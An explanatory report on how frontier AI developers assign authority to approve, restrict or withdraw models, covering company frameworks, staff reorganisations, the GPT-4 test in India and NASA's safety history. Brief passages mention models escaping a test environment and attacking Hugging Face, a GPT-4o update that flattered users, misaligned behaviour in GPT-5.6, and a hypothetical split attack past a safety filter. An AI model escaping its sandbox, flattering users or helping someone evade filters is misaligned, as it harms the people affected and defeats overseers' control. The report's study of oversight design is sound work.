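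The accountable executive decides on day 10 to release the model without the extra tests, but only for 60 days, with a cap on use, to 200 business customers whose identity the company has checked. The decision record includes the chief risk officer's objection and a condition that will end the release early, which is one confirmed case of the model helping someone break into a system without permission.

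At two in the morning on day 41, a responder sees an alert about one customer's account. A contractor for that customer has used the model to break into a hospital supplier's network, getting past the filter by asking for the attack in small steps. The incident commander on duty rates the event 3 and suspends the account. The release record covers this situation, so the commander also turns the model off for all 200 customers without waiting for permission. Responders find the note about split attacks in the register and know where to look. Evaluators reproduce the attack by noon.

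The incident commander has no authority to turn the model back on. Evaluators add split attacks to their tests, and deployment staff rebuild the filter. This time the chief risk officer gets a larger sample, and the filter blocks 970 of 1,000 attacks. That result would be very unlikely if the filter's true block rate were below 95%. The accountable executive restores access on day 55.

| Step | Who decides | Who advises | Who is told | What record passes on |
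|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result, day 1 | Head of evaluation | Outside red-teamers | Accountable executive, risk owner, chief risk officer, responders | Score, model version, limits of the test |
| Conditional release, day 10 | Accountable executive | Evaluators, risk owner, chief risk officer, lawyers | Chief executive, board's safety committee, responders | Conditions, reasons, objection, event that ends the release |
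| Incident, day 41 | Incident commander | Evaluators, deployment staff, lawyers | Accountable executive and risk owner within half an hour, board's safety committee that morning | Timed log, severity rating, steps of the attack |
| Return to service, day 55 | Accountable executive | Evaluators, risk owner, chief risk officer | Board's safety committee, responders, customers | New tests, filter results, revised conditions |

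The chief risk officer's objection was reasonable, but acting on it would not have prevented the incident, because the company would have learned nothing about split attacks from two more weeks of testing whole ones. The relevant warning was in the evaluators' note, which the accountable executive had when approving the release, so the board knows to ask that executive about the note. It may conclude that the decision was fair, since the conditions kept the number of customers small and let the company withdraw the model within hours. Without the register, the directors would probably have heard a partial account from each of three departments.

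### One person answers, but several teams do the work

An executive who is accountable for testing, release and response could end up judging their own work. This objection is largely right if everyone involved reports to that executive. Suppose the executive wrongly dismisses one dangerous test result in ten. If a reviewer also errs one time in ten, and their errors are unrelated, only one dangerous result in 100 gets past both. Now suppose the reviewer depends on the executive for promotion and agrees half the time without really looking. Then 5.5 in 100 get through, and the company loses half the benefit of the review.

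The objection is weaker against linked teams, because answering for a piece of work is different from doing it. The Bank of England took this view in its response to the parliamentary commission, writing that senior people in large organisations have to delegate tasks, but that delegating must not dilute their responsibility. In the invented case, the accountable executive answered for everything but made only two of the four decisions, and could not change the test result that the first of them was based on.

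That separation needs protection, since a determined executive could still pressure the evaluators. The head of evaluation and the chief risk officer should be able to speak to the board without asking the executive, who should not have sole power to dismiss them or set their pay. Internal auditors should be outside the executive's department. The review after an incident needs the most care, because it may find that the executive's own release decision caused the incident. The chief risk officer or the auditors should write that review and send it directly to the board.

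Choosing the executive is harder. Under the main international standards for risk management, ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, top managers are accountable for managing risk and a separate body for overseeing them. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) found that AI companies vary in whether they give the job to one person or a group, and found little guidance on fitting it to different kinds of company. The accountable executive can sit close to the board at Anthropic or OpenAI, where frontier AI is the main product, but might be several layers below the parent company's directors at Google or Microsoft.

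A safety executive with no power over products would take the blame for releases they could not stop. The chief executive can stop a release, but has a large stake in each launch and little time to read test reports. The best compromise is probably a senior executive who can delay any release and whose bonus does not depend on launch dates. The chief executive could overrule that person, but only in writing and with a copy to the board.

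British banks have a similar structure. UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* describes a proposal to assign the most important responsibilities in a bank to specific senior individuals, and rules of this kind took effect in March 2016. The rules make those individuals directly accountable for failures in their areas, and a regulator enforces them. An AI developer that voluntarily names an accountable executive gets a weaker version, because that person answers only to colleagues and directors. The law adds different requirements in different places, such as the division of roles in the EU's code of practice.

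### Too many lines

Bankers have the opposite complaint, that several lines of control blur responsibility and slow everything down. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that banks' three lines of control appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had blurred, that staff followed processes without using judgment, and that the people in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge front-line staff.

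Ten years later FMSB credited the model with focusing attention on checks and balances, but also listed siloed knowledge, disputed accountabilities and excessive duplication among its effects. These criticisms carry some weight because FMSB is an industry body whose members use the model. Some large banks have added a "line 1.5" of control staff to help the front line manage its risks, and FMSB warns that splitting lines this way can fragment responsibility. The trade publication Risk.net's article *The three lines of defence* names HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander among the banks that have revised their frameworks. Dealers complained that putting risk controllers in the front line was expensive and made it top-heavy.

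The evidence on either side is thin. *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (2015) noted that researchers had done little systematic analysis of how the design of internal controls affects governance. Banks that had three lines of defence still failed, which counts somewhat against that model. Its defenders can always reply that those banks implemented it badly, which is difficult to test.

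Some of the complaints apply less to linked teams, because only one person decides at each step and everyone else advises. The chief risk officer can object to a release and have the objection recorded, but cannot delay the release just by failing to reply. In an emergency, the second line reviews the response afterwards instead of approving it in advance.

FMSB found that involving people from all the lines early works better than having them challenge a decision late. Campos and colleagues similarly recommend doing as much of the risk work as possible before the final training run, so that only the measurements and an open-ended search for new dangers remain once the company has a model to test. If the chief risk officer in the invented case had helped design the filter test, the argument about sample size could have happened months before anyone promised customers a launch date.

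The drawback of early involvement is that people who helped design a test will be slower to see what is wrong with it. A developer can limit this by having one member of the risk team help with the design and another review the result. It can also reserve the full process for serious risks. A risk owner can deal with a level 1 fault alone, but it is reasonable for two teams to do overlapping checks when the harm would be irreversible.

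The commission's point about status is the hardest to address, because a new organisation chart does not give anyone the standing to disagree with a powerful colleague. In the invented case, the chief risk officer lost the argument on day 10, kept the job, and was still free to write a critical review for the board after the incident. At a company where losing such arguments ends careers, the second line will soon stop disagreeing with the first.

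## Who can approve or block a model at the leading developers?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they choose makes the final decision on a release. Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with one named officer. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft leave the decision to councils or groups of executives, and xAI has published the least about who decides. Each company has staff who test models and can raise objections, but at most of them nobody below the board can stop a release that top management wants.

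### OpenAI's route to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities that could be dangerous. Self-improvement here means speeding up AI research. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice create a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development too.

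Staff compile their automated test results in a Capabilities Report. This goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies by outsiders.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, match each one to a safeguard, and estimate how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and suggest stronger ones or a more limited release.

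The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can accept or reject it. OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster", so leadership can also decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The filibuster rule sensibly prevents a committee from blocking a launch just by failing to meet. But leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and members serve one-year terms that leadership may renew. A member who keeps recommending against launches therefore needs the leadership they opposed to renew their term each year. As a partial protection, OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits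 for very sensitive material. A chief executive could still overrule the group, but would find it hard to hide this from other staff.

This procedure applies only to risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Ten days after the date on the framework, the company launched the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Flattery was not one of the three tracked abilities, and the same revision had moved persuasion out of the framework, so its rules did not require the Safety Advisory Group to review the update.

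In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements. It covers harmful manipulation and sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. But OpenAI refers readers to the 2025 document for the details of who approves a deployment.

The 2025 framework only partly covers internal deployment. An AI agent that only staff will use needs the full review if it substantially extends what AI can do. A model with High cybersecurity ability also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. Ordinary internal use of a less capable model requires neither the review nor the safeguards.

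OpenAI has separate teams for incidents, with their own response plans, connected to the release procedure mainly by a fast track. If a severe risk develops quickly, staff can ask the Safety Advisory Group to handle a report urgently, and the group's chair should coordinate the immediate response with leadership. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also gave safety drills a lower priority because it preferred to attack its own safeguards continuously. Such attacks are a good way to find weak safeguards, but they don't test whether the right person will respond to an emergency at night.

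### The promised rewrite, and the reviews that came first

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company said most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI had slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

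Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards and security controls the model needs. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. By August, however, it had a model that might already have reached it, and it had not published the standards.

Developers have a fair excuse for writing the rules late, since detailed safeguards for a model nobody has built would involve a lot of guesswork. But by then, the people writing the rules know which model they will apply to and how much strict rules would hurt the developer.

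OpenAI was also losing the people who ran the old procedure. Axios lists several recent departures, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to oversee the framework with the leader of the safety organisation. The head of preparedness leads the technical work, according to a SiliconANGLE report from December 2025, when the post was vacant. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, as saying that teams would be unable to continue their work until their training runs met the new requirements.

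No rewritten framework appears to have come out by early December 2026, but OpenAI described a new set of reviews on 18 November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one to the next.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff who train and test it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) | Isolation and monitoring |
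| Internal deployment | Employees doing practical work | Increasingly, the model's own good behaviour and controls on the system around it, along with monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company | The same protections, for wider access |

At each review, OpenAI considers whether the protections are enough for what the model can do and what it will be able to reach. Moving from research to internal deployment is a large step because employees can then give the model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, the company's code and its internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarizes the announcement. OpenAI then watches for attempts to get around restrictions or send sensitive data where it shouldn't go.

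Reviewing a model before staff use it improves on the 2025 procedure, which concentrated on external releases. It gives somebody a chance to object before thousands of employees depend on the model. A review would not catch everything. The long-running model that OpenAI described in July failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI says it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

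The announcement is less clear about who conducts the reviews. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Under the 2025 framework, the group assesses every covered deployment. If it now reviews only some of the moves between stages, whoever chooses which ones has a good deal of power over what gets released.

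### Anthropic requires two approvals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, bases decisions on Risk Reports. The company publishes one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and the riskiest models it uses internally. Staff specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. Some trusted outsiders usually comment too.

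The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.

The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant training and deployment decisions, checking major contracts against the policy, making sure the work has enough resources and settling questions of interpretation. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take the post. A co-founder is much harder to ignore than a compliance manager, but someone who leads a company's science also has reasons to want its models to go ahead.

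The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. It is most naturally read as requiring both to approve, so either can block a model. In practice the officer's veto is probably weaker than the chief executive's, unless the board would protect an officer who used it.

The officer also receives reports from staff who think the company has broken the policy. This could be a problem if the complaint is about a decision the officer approved, but Anthropic has dealt with it fairly well. Staff can report anonymously or go to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and a board member is among the recipients of complaints about the officer's own conduct. The board gets a quarterly update on all these reports. At least 200 employees also see the full Risk Report and could notice if the public version were misleading.

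#### When rivals' risks enter the argument

A company may argue that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk because rivals' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must also explicitly approve the Risk Report.

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are reasonable, but the leadership that wants the release would also decide whether the company has met them. Anthropic's version seems better on this point, because the argument that rivals are already doing it is tempting,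 and people other than the executives should have to accept it.

#### Internal models and incidents

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release. When it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model that only staff use, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of serious misbehaviour or automated research. Outsiders may therefore learn about such a model some time after employees have started using it.

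Anthropic carries out an earlier review before it deploys a model internally, which its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers in one section. In another section, Claude, the company's own model, reviews the risk assessment. A model may well spot errors its makers missed, but it's an odd choice to review a chapter about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy no longer includes the promise to write and rehearse incident-response procedures that METR found in an earlier version. Anthropic may well keep these procedures elsewhere, since it has a separate document for its legal duties, but the policy no longer connects the people who approve a model with the people who would have to withdraw it.

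### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures would keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to pause. The 24 February version dropped this commitment.

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore moved its more demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it will promote but does not promise to follow alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a second argument, that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit a model had crossed a threshold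 when crossing it meant very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could replace all of the company's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

In the first case, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. In the second case, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then match their precautions before going ahead.

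Under the second condition, Anthropic's policy requires no delay when the company has close rivals at the frontier and even one of them is careless. This is the most worrying situation and also the most likely, since the Future of Life Institute gave failing safety grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral in summer 2026.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). In its July policy, it added that it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer even where no commitment applies. These statements add little, since any company is free to pause.

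Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, were fairly negative about the change at first but became more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones. They conclude that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise the company wouldn't honor. They also value the Risk Reports because critics can examine a company's explanation of why it went ahead.

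But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, whereas a report that admits high risk but defends the release will not get the same reaction. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own.

Some people feel misled about whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is binding. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said it was. The critic was responding to a written admission that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression.

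The honesty argument is a good reason to drop a promise that the company expected to break, but a weaker reason to keep so few fixed commitments. Williams and Freund suggest, for example, that Anthropic could have required the board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain level of capability. This would take little effort and would not put the company behind its rivals.

The change also makes it harder for the Responsible Scaling Officer to block a model, even though the officer's formal powers are much the same. Under the old policy, the officer could cite a rule that the chief executive had publicly accepted. Now, in most situations, the officer has to win an argument about whether the benefits justify the risk, while colleagues are keen to launch.

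### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other four companies described their procedures more briefly in the frameworks they published in 2025.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses thresholds called critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. A corporate governance body must find the argument adequate before general release. The September 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced abilities in AI research. In the February 2025 version, Google listed its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and its Trust and Compliance Council as bodies that might approve the response to a dangerous model, but did not specify which of them makes the final decision.

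Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, research and product teams assess a model's remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. If a model reaches the high-risk threshold, Meta restricts it to a small research team. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta stops developing it.

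Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Staff send them an assessment and a recommendation, in which they must argue that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The framework is also subject to internal audit and board oversight.

xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, has more to do with test scores than with people. The company would deploy a model if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, and if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Fixed numbers have an advantage over a committee, since nobody can talk a score down in a meeting. But a model that lies 49% of the time would pass the second test, so the limit gives very little protection. xAI also said it intended to appoint an owner for each major risk.

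| Developer | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Internal use | Same people handle incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Evaluation staff, sometimes outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Board | Safety review before staff use, since 2026 | No, separate response teams with a fast track to the advisory group |
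| Anthropic | Internal specialists | The same specialists, with criticism from colleagues | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust must approve in some cases | Covered for the riskiest models | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind | Evaluation staff | Authors of the safety case | A corporate governance body | Presumably Google's top management | Covered for large-scale use of models with advanced AI research abilities | Unclear |
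| Meta | Research and product teams, other reviewers | The same teams | A leadership team | Presumably the chief executive | Restricted to a small team above the high threshold | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Assessment staff | The same staff | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Board oversight | Tests begin during training, but a separate approval for staff use is unclear | Unclear |
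| xAI | Company's own testers | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, though risk owners might |

The last column is the emptiest. Readers of these frameworks can usually work out who would approve a model, but not easily whether that person would be involved if it had to be withdrawn.

### How SaferAI marked the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The governance criteria cover decision-making, advisory and challenge functions, audit, board-level oversight, risk culture and transparency.

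Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54% overall, with 75% for governance, 54% for treating risks, 47% for identifying them and 39% for analysing them. These four scores average 53.75%, so governance seems to count for about a quarter of the total.

Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% because they mentioned a related role without describing it in detail, and more than half of the 12 companies scored zero. Seven scored zero for involving internal audit.

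Advisory committees and systems for tracking risks also affect how companies make these decisions. OpenAI has such a committee, the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic has improved its tracking since SaferAI published its marks. Its Risk Reports, introduced two months later, must record how safeguards have changed since the previous report and whether earlier decisions to use models internally still look reasonable.

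Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing, and don't make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Vague wording is partly a sensible response to uncertainty, but it means outsiders can rarely show that a company broke its own rules.

These marks cover only what the documents state, and they measure whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. A company could get credit for an advisory committee whose advice has never changed a launch. Even Anthropic, the top scorer, has not always followed its written policy. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, in 2024, it found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and outsiders know about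 them only because it chose to publish them.

### The GPT-4 test in India

A more serious lapse happened in 2022, before any of these frameworks existed. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release, but Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval.

Kevin Roose reported the test in the *New York Times* in June 2024, drawing on the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article came out, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. It also confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but said the board approved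 them later.

OpenAI's directors had not known either. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that they found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

The test's small size may largely explain why it wasn't treated as a launch. Product teams at a search company run small experiments all the time to help them decide whether to launch something. For the people in India who got the answers, though, the model was already deployed. A release rule therefore needs to state how many outside users count as a release, and the safest threshold is a single user.

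The safety board also could not physically stop a release. Microsoft had the model and could serve it, so staff could skip the board's approval through haste or ignorance. A developer could fix this by configuring its computers to serve a model to outside users only if the system holds a recorded approval for that version. OpenAI has done something similar for emergencies. According to IT之家, it built its new halt control into the infrastructure that runs its models, so that stopping a model does not depend on each research project having its own off switch.

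No serious harm from the Indian test has come to light, and the later approval may mean that the model would have passed a review beforehand. But a board that reviews a test afterwards can no longer prevent harm from it, and a refusal would mainly embarrass the two companies whose staff sit on the board.

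## Should the safety team report to research or stand apart?

The people who approve a model at OpenAI depend on what the company's safety staff tell them about it. Since July 2026 those staff have worked for an executive who also leads research. People in other industries have long asked whether this kind of arrangement makes safety staff more useful or easier to ignore, and some industries have evidence on it.

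### The July 2026 reorganisation

In early July Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told colleagues he was leaving. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had led safety systems since 2024, when Lilian Weng left to co-found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. His departure followed a reorganisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the changes in a memo to staff, which WIRED's Maxwell Zeff reported.

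The safety teams would now report to Amelia (Mia) Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend), became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, replaced Heidecke as interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", which had made release cycles much shorter and created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to WIRED, Chen said safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 that week and said the model showed worrying kinds of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier ones.

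Chen makes a good argument about speed. If a separate safety team needs two weeks to get familiar with a new model before it can test the model properly, that takes up a twelfth of a 24-week release cycle but half of a four-week one. A team that has watched the model during training can skip most of those two weeks.

Critics say a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* traces the reporting line from the safety teams to Glaese and then to Chen. Either of them could therefore settle a disagreement between safety and research before anyone outside research heard of it. Faster releases make this worse, because each week of delay takes up more of the schedule and safety staff will face more pressure not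 to ask for a delay.

Both sides may overstate how much changed. The Next Web counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI put its safety organisation under a research lead, so the teams were probably not very independent before. Glaese's background is in alignment, and the Safety Advisory Group still makes recommendations on releases. A joint head also has some power that a separate head of safety lacks, because when Glaese set out the new training requirements in August, researchers heard them from their own management.

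### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which specialised in catastrophic risk, at the end of July, weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that senior staff in existing teams took over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public.

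OpenAI denied this the next day. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget apologized for its earlier version of the story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), which reports that the only change was the removal of Dylan Scandinaro as head of preparedness. Constantin also added OpenAI's denial, but noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the division of work by subject.

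In both accounts, specialists still assess each kind of risk but no longer work under a head of preparedness. The accounts differ mainly on whether to call this arrangement a team.

Whether anyone has time to consider all the risks together matters more than where the safety team reports. Suppose the cybersecurity lead and the self-improvement lead each find that a model falls just short of their threshold. The model might be more dangerous than either lead would conclude alone, since it could break into computers and use them to improve itself. Jain could notice this, but also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

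In December 2025 OpenAI advertised the post with a salary of $555,000 plus equity (Fortune, 2025), and Sam Altman warned applicants that the job would be stressful. Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 and held the post for about six months. He remains at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

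### Earlier changes to the safety teams

OpenAI has rearranged its safety staff repeatedly since 2024.

- May 2024: OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people, after both leaders left. The company had promised the team 20% of its computing power. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".
- October 2024: Miles Brundage, head of the AGI Readiness team, resigned to have more independence and freedom to publish. OpenAI disbanded the team and spread its members around the company, according to Rafieyan, in *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI*.
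- April 2025: Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had taken over preparedness the previous July, announced a new role at the company as an intern. The newsletter Obsolete reported that he had stepped down as head of preparedness weeks earlier.
- February 2026: OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and moved its six or seven members to other work. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist.
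- July 2026: Achiam and Heidecke announced that they were leaving, the safety teams moved under Glaese, and preparedness lost its head.

This may be less serious than it looks. The staff who stayed often did similar work elsewhere in the company, and other departments were losing leaders too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy among those who left within a month, and attributes the changes mainly to strategy.

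Staffing figures are rare. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former researcher who later described the GPT-4 test in India, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. He attributed the departures to people "individually giving up" rather than to any coordinated decision.

The short tenures are more worrying than the number of closed teams. Neither Candela nor Scandinaro ran preparedness for a full year. Someone who objects to a launch needs colleagues who trust their judgment, and that trust takes time to earn. If the head of preparedness changed every year, each new one would start most arguments at a disadvantage, wherever the job sat on the organisation chart.

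### What each arrangement is good for

Safety staff inside research can influence a model while it is still easy to change. They know what data went into it, which experiments went badly and what worries the researchers haven't written down. If they spot a problem early, the researchers may be able to fix it by changing the training data. A separate team might discover the same problem in the week of the launch, when fixing it would mean retraining the model and disappointing customers. Integration should therefore reduce late surprises and the need for vetoes.

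A separate team is better able to object. It can keep its own budget, including the computing power for tests, which researchers would otherwise want for training. Outsiders will also give more weight to its finding that a model is safe, because the team's boss did not build the model.

The argument about careers is stronger than it first appears. In the invented launch decision from earlier, an accident would cost $5 billion and a week's delay would cost $20 million. Suppose an evaluator sees signs of a fault, and there is a 10% chance that it is real and would cause the accident. The expected loss is $500 million, so it is well worth delaying a week to check. But nine times out of ten the evaluator will find nothing, and the week will seem wasted.

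A good evaluator raises many concerns that turn out to be false alarms. After a few weeks of these, a research manager could decide in good faith that the evaluator is an alarmist and promote someone else. The person who sets the evaluator's pay should therefore judge whether each concern was reasonable at the time, and should not be under pressure to meet the launch date.

### What happened at NASA

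NASA, the US space agency, tried for decades to keep its safety staff both close to its engineers and independent of them. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts, because a piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing at launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the accident as much to NASA's culture and structure as to the foam.

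NASA had told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", but they found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without analysis to support the decision, even when they had the tools to do better. Safety staff were also not deeply involved in the meetings where managers reviewed flights. People across the programme had grown used to foam strikes without a sound engineering reason for tolerating them.

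Funding was a large part of the problem at NASA. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made the agency set up separate safety offices, but their funding was tied to the programmes they were meant to oversee. After the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, a commission recommended a safety office independent of the programmes, with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office within months but did not give its head that authority, and safety work across the agency still depended on other programmes and centres for funding.

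In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check. NASA had still not centralised the funding when the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003. NASA's independent safety office at headquarters did little for safety staff in the field who relied on the programmes for their budgets.

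So far this favours independence, but the investigators also found a problem that called for closer contact with managers rather than more separation. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team studied the foam strike. The team was well led and had the right expertise, but its instructions were vague and it had little direct connection to the Mission Management Team, which made the decisions about the flight. The investigators considered this the most compelling reason for the poor communication about the debris.

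Independent reviewers also made mistakes. In 1996 NASA was handing much of its shuttle work, including some safety responsibilities, to a single contractor. An advisory panel that Congress had created after the 1967 fire reviewed the contract and found no unacceptable risks from the change. Three years later, after several close calls, another review found that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify taking more risk. The first panel was independent enough, but it reviewed the arrangement before its effects had appeared.

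In 2002 a task force proposed that NASA's safety function should hold one of three "keys" needed to certify a launch, with NASA and its contractor holding the others. The Columbia investigators thought this imperfect, but agreed that an independent function should be able to halt preparations or intervene after launch. They also wanted a technical authority outside the shuttle programme to control engineering requirements and waivers (permissions to fly without meeting a requirement). The programme's managers could still choose their preferred launch date, but could not relax the requirements to meet it.

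One accident is limited evidence, especially as the investigators already knew the outcome. Inquiries follow accidents, so they don't examine agencies whose safety staff depend on the programmes they check but whose rockets don't crash. The investigators also warned that an organisation's culture can survive reorganisations and changes of leadership.

David Robinson, who resigned as OpenAI's safety transparency lead in October 2026, describes a similar problem there. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thinks OpenAI mostly fixes problems after they appear, and that AI companies use far less redundancy than the nuclear and aviation industries. If he is right, giving the safety teams a different boss would help only a little.

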